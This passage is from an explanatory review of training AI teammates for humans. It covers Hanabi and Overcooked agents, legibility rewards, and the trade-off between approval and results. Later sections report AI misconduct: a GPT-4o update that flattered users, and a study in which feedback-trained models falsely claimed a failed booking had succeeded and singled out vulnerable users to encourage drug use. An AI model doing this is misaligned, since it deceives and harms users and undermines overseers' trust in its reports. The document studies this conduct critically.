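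Two experts playing together averaged 23.14 points because they shared conventions from the forums where serious players discuss the game. The agent had learned its habits from games on a site with a broader mix of players, and an agent can play much like the average human and still be hard for a particular group to understand.

The paper reports scores but no ratings. The 2025 Hanabi follow-up collected ratings but left out piKL3 because its developers hadn't made the trained model public.

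### Learning from a human-like partner

An agent can also pick up human habits from its training partner, without an explicit penalty. Nicholas Kantack's *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* describes Cyclone, a Hanabi agent that scores each move with a weighted sum of twelve factors, such as the chance that the move plays a playable card. Suppose playing a playable card has a weight of 1 and discarding a safe card has a weight of 0.1. A card that is certainly safe to discard but has a 50% chance of being playable is worth 0.5 if played and 0.1 if discarded, so Cyclone plays it.

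Kantack first adjusted the weights to match 376 of his own decisions. This version chose the same move as him 64% of the time. He then trained a second version to score well with the first as its partner. The second version won a competition in which 21 people played two games with each agent. It averaged 16.5 points, about four more than the agent Kantack considered the previous best with people.

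The winning version had moved away from Kantack's own style. It discarded more often, probably so that its partner wouldn't have to, and put over six times as much weight on its partner playing a playable card. An agent can therefore be a good partner for a person without playing like one. People may not mind some of these differences, because a partner who takes over the discarding is useful even if nobody expected it. The paper gives no ratings, so it can't show whether the competitors who scored well with Cyclone also liked it.

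In *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies in Human-Agent Teaming*, bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of training directly with self-play. They had 62 students herd virtual cows into a circle with one of three agents. The agents moved in the same way and differed only in how they chose which cow to chase. One followed a rule derived from human play, one had learned by self-play, and one had learned alongside the rule-based agent.

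The researchers measured how closely each agent's route overlapped with those of human pairs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rule-based agent's overlap was 0.118 higher than the self-play agent's. The agent trained with the rule-based one had an overlap 0.049 higher than the self-play agent's (p = 0.003), so training with a human-like partner closed about 40% of the gap. This agent's choice of cows was significantly more human-like than the self-play agent's only with five cows, the hardest setting.

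The participants' own routes were about equally typical whichever agent they had, which bin Kamruddin and colleagues interpret as people adapting well to all three. The study shows that this training makes an agent more human-like, but the results don't cover completion times or opinions, so they don't show how the training affects performance or whether people appreciate it.

*Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023) has the developer state the agent's convention in plain language. One instruction for Hanabi tells the agent to play any card whose color its partner has just pointed out, and to answer every other move with a color hint. The method turns this instruction into specific questions, such as whether to play the card in a certain position after a certain hint. Because a partner can read the convention before the game, it doesn't have to be typical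 of human play. The instruction resembles the settings in McDonald and Gonzalez's Overcooked experiment, where people found a partner more effective and more enjoyable if they could control its behavior themselves.

### Rewarding readable intentions

Legibility training rewards an agent for actions that reveal its goal. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, use a reward based on Bayes' rule. If all goals are equally likely beforehand, the reward for taking action a in state x while pursuing goal n is

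P(n | x, a) = P(x, a | n) / Σₘ P(x, a | m),

where m runs over all the possible goals. An action earns a lot if it is much more likely under the agent's real goal than under the others.

In the earlier example, the chef steps up on 90% of trips to the top pot and sidesteps on 5%. On trips to the bottom pot, the chef steps up 30% of the time and sidesteps 0.5% of the time. When the agent is heading to the top pot, this reward gives 0.75 for stepping up and 0.91 for sidestepping, so the agent learns to sidestep. The paper also gives a simplified formula without the denominator. Taken literally, it would give 0.9 for stepping up and 0.05 for sidestepping. This would reward predictability, which means taking the usual action for the goal, and lose the comparison with other goals that makes an action legible.

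Faria and colleagues tested teams of two AI agents that had to collect six food items in a set order. Only the leader knew the order, and both agents had to reach an item to pick it up, so the follower had to infer the next target from the leader's movements. They trained an ordinary pair and then trained a legible leader to work with the ordinary follower. A legible leader may take a longer route to stay clear of the wrong items, but on grids from 5 × 5 to 20 × 20 squares, teams with a legible leader needed about as many steps as teams with an ordinary leader, or fewer.

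Legibility can require extra steps from the leader, but the team may make up for them if the follower understands the goal sooner. However, this follower inferred the goal by Bayesian reasoning, much as the reward assumes, and never got distracted, whereas a person might mistake the detour for a change of plan.

Every legibility method needs a model of the observer, and the easiest one to build is a copy of the agent. In *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior* (2022), a simulated robot heads for one of three corners. Ordinary training teaches it to walk to a nearby wall and follow it, which can leave the goal ambiguous. The legible version follows the wall that rules out the other corners, or walks through the middle if following either wall would be misleading. For simplicity, the experiment assumes that the observer values each move exactly as the robot does. The method allows a different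 observer model, but building one would require finding out what real people expect.

*The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) extends this approach from agents with a single destination to agents with any policy. Training reduces the distance between the agent's actual policy and the one an observer would infer from its actions. For example, an agent that collects rewards in areas of one color learns to keep off the other colors. The paper measures the gain in legibility as a ratio between the legible policy and the ordinary one, and this calculation again depends on the assumed observer.

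*Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) describes a 2015 study by Dragan and colleagues in which people had to act on their guess about a robot arm's goal. They significantly preferred legible movements, which revealed the goal early, to predictable ones, which took the most efficient path, and to ones that merely avoided obstacles. When a person has to respond to a partner's goal, knowing the goal early seems to matter more than seeing the expected path. The robot's movements were planned, not learned by trial and reward, but the study is some of the best evidence that people like agents designed to be legible, and it counts against training only for predictability.

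### Training out apparent blunders

After their first Hanabi experiment, Siu and colleagues proposed filters and heavier penalties for moves that break trust. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, their larger follow-up, make a similar proposal for dominated moves. The simplest version of such a penalty would be

r′ = r − c·d,

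where r is the ordinary reward, d is 1 if the move is dominated and 0 otherwise, and c is the size of the penalty. A filter would leave the training alone and delete dominated moves from the agent's options during play.

When participants pressed the button for questionable moves after the agent had played a card, the agent had known the card to be unplayable in 43% of cases. When they pressed it after a discard, the agent had known the card to be playable in 13% of cases. Such moves made up only about 1% or less of moves in games between AI agents, so participants seem to have noticed them readily. But a filter for these dominated moves would not address the other 57% of objections to plays and 87% of objections to discards.

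A filter that blocked discards of known playable cards and plays of known unplayable ones would probably lower an agent's score only slightly. Other-Play made such discards in about 0.1% of its moves and such plays in about 1.2%. If it makes 30 moves per game, the filter would step in about 0.4 times per game. If each replacement were a move the agent valued at 0.2 points less, its score would fall by about 0.08 points per game.

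But some of these moves may have a purpose. Certain versions of Hanabi don't allow discards when the team has all eight hint tokens. An agent with no useful hint to give might then play a worthless card, losing a life it can spare, because a pointless hint could mislead its partner. A filter would force it to give that hint. An agent with a private convention might use a strange discard as a signal, and filtering out that discard would break the convention. Retraining with the penalty is safer in that case, since the agent can learn other ways to communicate.

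Siu and colleagues want to remove moves that look dominated to a person even if they pay off later. They compare such moves to a famous AlphaGo move that observers first took for a mistake and later saw as decisive. Training out every move of this kind could lower the score by far more than 0.08 points, because it would remove some of the agent's best moves. It would also require a model of what people take for a mistake, which brings back the problem of the observer. Leahy and Siu suggest telling people about the move beforehand instead, which wouldn't lower the score.

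The follow-up also suggests a reward that combines the score with several measures of behavior, using their correlations with people's ratings to help set the weights. This could easily backfire. Action entropy correlated positively with ratings once the researchers left out RandomBot, so the reward would presumably favor more varied moves. The easiest way for an agent to earn that part of the reward is to act at random, and RandomBot had the highest action entropy and the lowest ratings.

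Neither Hanabi study built an agent with a penalty or filter for dominated moves, and this exact idea seems to be untested. Two existing agents come close. The search in piKL3 is a kind of filter against severe mistakes, and Cyclone has a negative weight for discarding a card that a hint has singled out. That weight was −0.5 in the version that imitated Kantack and −2 in the version that won the competition, so training made the agent more reluctant to do what Other-Play's partners complained about. Both agents scored well with people, but no one has measured how much these features contributed or whether players liked them.

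The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Participants could play four games with Other-Play and four with the same agent behind a filter, in random order. At the rates above, about 79% of them would see the unfiltered agent make at least one dominated move. The two agents would play identically on nearly all the remaining turns, so a difference in ratings would be much easier to interpret than the one between SmartBot and Other-Play. The experiment could also reuse the statements about consistency and human-like actions from Zhang and colleagues' Overcooked survey, and pause occasionally so players could guess the agent's next move. These additions would show whether the filter made the agent more predictable or just less annoying.

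## Should AI teammates be optimized for human approval or for joint results?

Developers training an AI teammate can reward results, such as soups delivered or patients correctly diagnosed, or approval, such as high ratings or a decision to use the partner again. In most of the Overcooked studies the choice would have made little difference, because the agents with the best scores also had the best ratings. The choice matters when scores and ratings diverge, and training may widen that gap because it reinforces whatever behavior earns the reward, including unintended ways of winning approval.

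### Arguments for approval

An AI teammate can't help people who don't use it. Suppose a medical AI would prevent 10 errors a month if doctors used it for every case, but they dislike it and use it for only half. It would prevent about 5. A weaker AI that could prevent 7, but that doctors use for 90% of their cases, would prevent about 6.3. Disuse also happened at the paper mills, where operators rejected their automated controllers.

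The main cause of disuse isn't a reason to train AI teammates for approval, though. In a 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley attribute disuse mostly to false alarms, which designers often cause by overlooking how rare the dangerous event is. Suppose an alarm detects 99% of dangerous events and goes off in 1% of safe situations. If one situation in 1,000 is dangerous, only about 9% of its alarms are real. Making this alarm more likable wouldn't reduce the false alarms that lead operators to ignore it.

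A developer can also measure the harm from disuse without asking for ratings. The figures of 5 and 6.3 errors are both results measured with doctors who are free to ignore the assistant. Most of the game experiments don't measure this harm, because participants had to keep playing with the partner they were given.

Experts may be the first to reject a partner, as with Other-Play in Hanabi, and their cooperation often matters most. This is another argument for optimizing for approval, but experts are also better at recognizing bad play, which is a reason to ask them what is wrong with an agent rather than train it on everybody's ratings.

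The best argument for optimizing for approval is that working together can be valuable in itself. McDonald and Gonzalez point out that people may care about how they reach an outcome as well as what they achieve. All-AI teams already outperform people at several tasks, so when little is at stake, the main reason to include a human may be that the human wants to take part. In a cooking game, for example, a high score doesn't make up for nobody enjoying the game.

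This argument doesn't depend on approval leading to better results later. But it applies mainly when the people who enjoy the work are also the ones affected by a worse outcome. Ratings also don't exactly measure enjoyment, which becomes a problem when an agent learns to maximize them.

### Arguments for results

In medicine or driving, much of the harm from a bad outcome falls on people outside the team. A patient who gets a wrong diagnosis gains little from the doctor having enjoyed using the software. The imaginary managers in Collins and colleagues' study also cared more about accuracy when the stakes were higher.

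However, the results developers can measure are often incomplete. A system scored only on correct diagnoses gets no credit for helping the doctor explain the decision to a frightened patient. Doctors' ratings of the system might reflect that help. Even in a game, the official score may leave out much of what the players want.

Ratings can also be wrong about results. In METR's first trial, for example, developers wrongly believed that AI had sped them up. This is a good reason not to use ratings as the final measure, but people's reactions can still help find problems, as with the button for marking questionable moves in Hanabi.

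The most serious objection to optimizing for approval is that the system may learn to please people instead of helping them. Much of the evidence comes from chatbots, which can win approval with words alone, while a game partner such as an Overcooked agent has few ways to flatter anyone.

### OpenAI's over-agreeable update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users and flattered them too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

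OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer earns more when

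0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w,

which is true when w is greater than one third. Below that weight, user ratings can improve the model in other ways without making flattery pay. Above it, training favors the flattering answer, even though the primary signal still prefers the candid one.

OpenAI's pre-launch tests didn't catch the problem. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the positive user data. It later called this the wrong decision.

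The case is good evidence that approval can mislead a developer, but it doesn't show how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. The update combined several changes, including one to how the model used its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. The expert testers' warning was also a subjective impression, yet it proved more accurate than the measurements. The mistake was therefore letting many quick ratings outweigh a few careful judgments, rather than listening to people at all.

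In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help when users eventually discover that a flattering answer was bad, but it won't help much if they never find out.

### Models that learn to manipulate users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when user feedback is the only reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), they started with a small language model that its developer had already trained to be safe, then repeated these steps:

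1. The model talks to simulated users, played by another language model, which also simulates their ratings.
2. Training makes replies with especially good ratings more likely and replies with especially bad ratings less likely.
3. The updated model talks to new simulated users.

In one scenario, the model tries to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure and tends to give a bad rating when told about it. The model learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. A user doesn't have to be gullible to believe the lie, because they can't see what the tool did.

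In another scenario, users asked a chatbot therapist about harmful behavior such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users would reward the model for encouraging the behavior, it learned to identify those users from their background information and encourage them, while giving most other users appropriate advice. A developer who looked only at average behavior could easily miss this.

The usual safeguards were only partly effective. Mixing in safety training barely reduced the harmful behavior but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

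Williams and colleagues showed that a model can learn these strategies without anyone intending to teach them, but they used simulated users, so the experiment can't show how often real feedback would lead to this. The booking scenario is probably the most relevant to AI teammates, because a teammate that does part of the work out of sight could gain approval by hiding its mistakes. An Overcooked player can see whether the soup is in the pot, but a manager who gives an agent a long software task may see only the agent's report.

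### Do people prefer flattering assistants that serve them worse?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments about personal conflicts, with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a more critical one.

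In a 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, people who had chatted live with the flattering chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. Participants rated the quality of flattering replies about 9% higher, both in the live chats and in an imagined dispute.

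The imagined disputes are better evidence than the live chats that flattery served people badly, because outsiders had already judged who was at fault in them. In the live chats, some participants may have been in the right. Each person saw only one kind of reply, so nobody knowingly chose flattery over better advice.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an experiment that found a similar pattern. Agreeable models made people's attitudes more extreme and raised their opinions of themselves, yet people rated those models' answers as better.

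More flattery doesn't always earn more approval, though. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of the same language model: one with no special instructions, one told to put accuracy above agreement, and two told to be agreeable to different degrees. When a simulated user kept insisting on wrong answers, the accuracy-focused version ended up right on 81.9% of questions, the one with no special instructions on 59.6%, and the most agreeable one on 8.7%.

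Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions, such as whether a four-day workweek should become standard, with one of the four versions. They rated the accuracy-focused version as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and as less trustworthy than the ordinary one (an average of 3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26). But neither agreeable version got significantly better ratings than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users a good deal.

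The study doesn't show that people reject accuracy, because the policy questions had no right answer and the accuracy figures came from a different task. The instructions probably changed the model's tone as well as how often it disagreed, so participants may have disliked the way it disagreed. In a second study, 198 people each used one of the four versions to get feedback on emails they had written. The final emails didn't differ significantly in quality between versions, so this study found no clear evidence that flattery made them worse.

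The harm from flattery was clearer in a task with an objective result. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 students who were new to machine learning debugged two programs, each with a different chatbot. One chatbot supported their mistaken ideas and the other corrected them. Students relied on bad advice more often and did significantly worse with the flattering chatbot.

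Yet they rated the two chatbots as about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71% said they had noticed no difference. With only 24 people, the study could have missed a modest difference in ratings. Still, it suggests a different problem from a preference for flattery, since a developer comparing the chatbots by these ratings would have had no reason to choose the one that helped students more.

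People may also turn against flattery when they recognize it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) cites experiments in which sycophancy reduced trust when the chatbot was also very friendly, because the agreement seemed inauthentic. In these studies, people often rated a flattering assistant at least as highly as a more useful one, but none of the experiments asked them to choose between the two knowing how well each would serve them.

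### Pleasing someone and being predictable to them

An agent pleases a person if the person likes what it does, whether or not they could have predicted it. A partner that always points out mistakes may be predictable but unpleasant to work with, while a player may be very glad of a partner that surprises them with a clever rescue.

Flattery can be pleasing and predictable but useless. Suppose half of a person's plans are good. A candid partner praises 90% of the good plans and 10% of the bad ones, so a plan it praises has a 90% chance of being good. A flatterer praises 99% of the good plans and 95% of the bad ones. A person who always expected praise from it would be right 97% of the time, but a plan it praises has only a 51% chance of being good, compared with 50% before the praise.

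The two qualities also differ in how easily an agent can fake them. If researchers pause a game and ask the player what the partner will do next, compliments from the partner won't make the player's guess more accurate. An agent can still do well on this test by doing very little, as the nearly motionless simulated robots showed, so results need to be measured too. But the accuracy of players' guesses is a safer training target than their ratings of how predictable the partner seemed, which they may raise just because they like the partner.

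### Training on the human's own gain

A developer can also reward an agent for helping its partner achieve the partner's own goals. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, tried this in *Honor of Kings*, a video game in which two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base. They surveyed 30 players about what they wanted from a game. A high individual performance score (the "MVP score") received more votes than winning. The other most popular goals were taking part in team fights, spectacular moments and collecting resources.

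The simplest method is to add the human's rewards to the agent's own. This worked badly because the agent got credit for things the human would have achieved anyway. It learned to follow the human around for the whole game, and its team won so rarely that the researchers left it out of their tests with people.

Their solution was to reward only the agent's contribution. They first estimated V(s), the personal reward a human could expect from situation s when playing with the original agent. The human's gain from the agent's action a is then

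Δ(s, a) = E[G | s, a] − V(s),

where G is the human's total future reward, with later rewards counting for less. Training encourages actions according to

A(s, a) + α[Δ(s, a) − D(s)].

Here A is the action's advantage for the agent's original goal of winning, D is the average gain from actions that help the human, and α sets the importance of the human's goals. The researchers used α = 2.

Suppose a human can expect 3 points of personal reward, but 5 if the agent leaves a valuable monster for them to kill, a gain of 2. If helpful actions in this situation gain the human 1.5 points on average, the term in brackets is 0.5, which becomes 1 after multiplying by α. The agent learns to leave the monster as long as it loses less than 1 point of advantage toward winning by doing so. If it stands nearby and the human still expects 3 points, the gain is zero and the agent gets no credit.

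The same 30 players then played 20 games each, in a team with four copies of either the original agent or the new one. Half of them were among the top 1% of players and the other half among the top 30%. After each game they rated their teammates from 1 to 5:

| | Top 1%, original agent | Top 1%, new agent | Top 30%, original agent | Top 30%, new agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
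| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Overall preference | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

Both groups clearly preferred the new agent, even though they won fewer games with it and earned an extra $2 for each win. The better players were no harsher on the original, win-focused agent than the others, which is some evidence against the idea that experts always reject such agents first.

If each agent played half of the 600 games, the drop in wins of about 5 percentage points could easily be chance. But the win rate also fell slightly in simulations with 10,000 games per agent, so there probably is a small drop. At $2 per win, a 5-point drop would have cost players only about 10 cents per game. Gao and colleagues had also told participants that their teammates would help them with their individual goals, which may have made the original agent seem disappointing.

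Even if players knowingly accepted fewer wins, the experiment doesn't show that they did so for predictability. They got more of what they had said they wanted, and the researchers didn't measure whether the new agent was easier to anticipate. The training is also safer than training on ratings, because the agent had to improve things like kills and resources, which it couldn't do by flattering players. But the training still depends on choosing the right goals. In a team with several humans, one player's higher MVP score could come at another's expense.

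### Combining results and approval

Developers can combine results and approval in a single number, but the choice of weights can decide which agent looks better. Let W be the percentage of games won and P the preference rating, rescaled so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 100. The combined value is

(1 − w)W + wP,

where w is the weight on approval. For the top 1% of *Honor of Kings* players, this gives:

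| Weight on approval | Original agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52 | 47 |
| 10% | 52 | 50 |
| 20% | 52 | 53 |
| 50% | 52 | 63 |

The new agent is better if approval has a weight of more than about 16%. But this threshold depends on how win rates are scaled, so giving both measures equal weight is not a neutral choice. Suppose a designer thinks that only win rates between 45% and 55% are realistic and rescales that range to run from 0 to 100. The original agent now gets 70 for winning and the new one 17. With equal weights, the original agent is ahead by 61 to 48, and the new agent is better only if approval has a weight of more than about 65%.

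A developer could instead maximize results among agents that reach a minimum level of legibility. Suppose three agents deliver 10, 9 and 7 soups, and people correctly identify their goals 50%, 75% and 95% of the time. With a minimum of 70%, the developer would choose the second agent. Raising the minimum to 80% would leave only the third, which delivers two fewer soups.

Requiring a minimum level of legibility makes sense when poor legibility could cause harm that extra output can't make up for, as with a robot that moves heavy objects near people. The requirement may also reduce output only slightly, as in Faria and colleagues' simulations.

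A third possibility is to let the user decide. McDonald and Gonzalez's players enjoyed choosing their Overcooked partner's job, though they weren't setting an explicit trade-off between enjoyment and score. Gao and colleagues' agent allows more direct control. It estimates how well the team is doing, helps with the human's personal goals when that estimate is above a threshold, and otherwise plays to win. In simulations, raising the threshold increased the win rate but reduced how much the human achieved personally, so players could set it to the balance they prefer.

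### Who should set the weights?

In a game played for fun, the player should usually decide which to optimize for. Some people want to win and others want a pleasant evening, and a wrong choice does them little harm. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI also planned to let users choose among several default personalities, because one default couldn't suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

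User control is less suitable when people can't see what they are giving up. The students with the flattering chatbot could hardly have chosen the right amount of agreement, since most didn't notice that the two chatbots differed. A useful control would have to show how each setting affects results, for example that the more agreeable setting leaves more errors in the finished program.

When other people bear the consequences, the user shouldn't decide alone how to weigh approval against results. A doctor could reasonably choose how much an assistant explains and how bluntly it disagrees, but the hospital should set a minimum for accuracy, and patients should have some say in it. Developers have to choose the defaults, but they have a conflict of interest. Cheng and colleagues argue that companies have little commercial reason to reduce flattery because it makes people want to return. OpenAI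 has said it is exploring democratic ways for users to influence its defaults. That could make the choice of weights more legitimate, but if the process just counts which answers people like, it would have the same weakness as the thumbs-up button.
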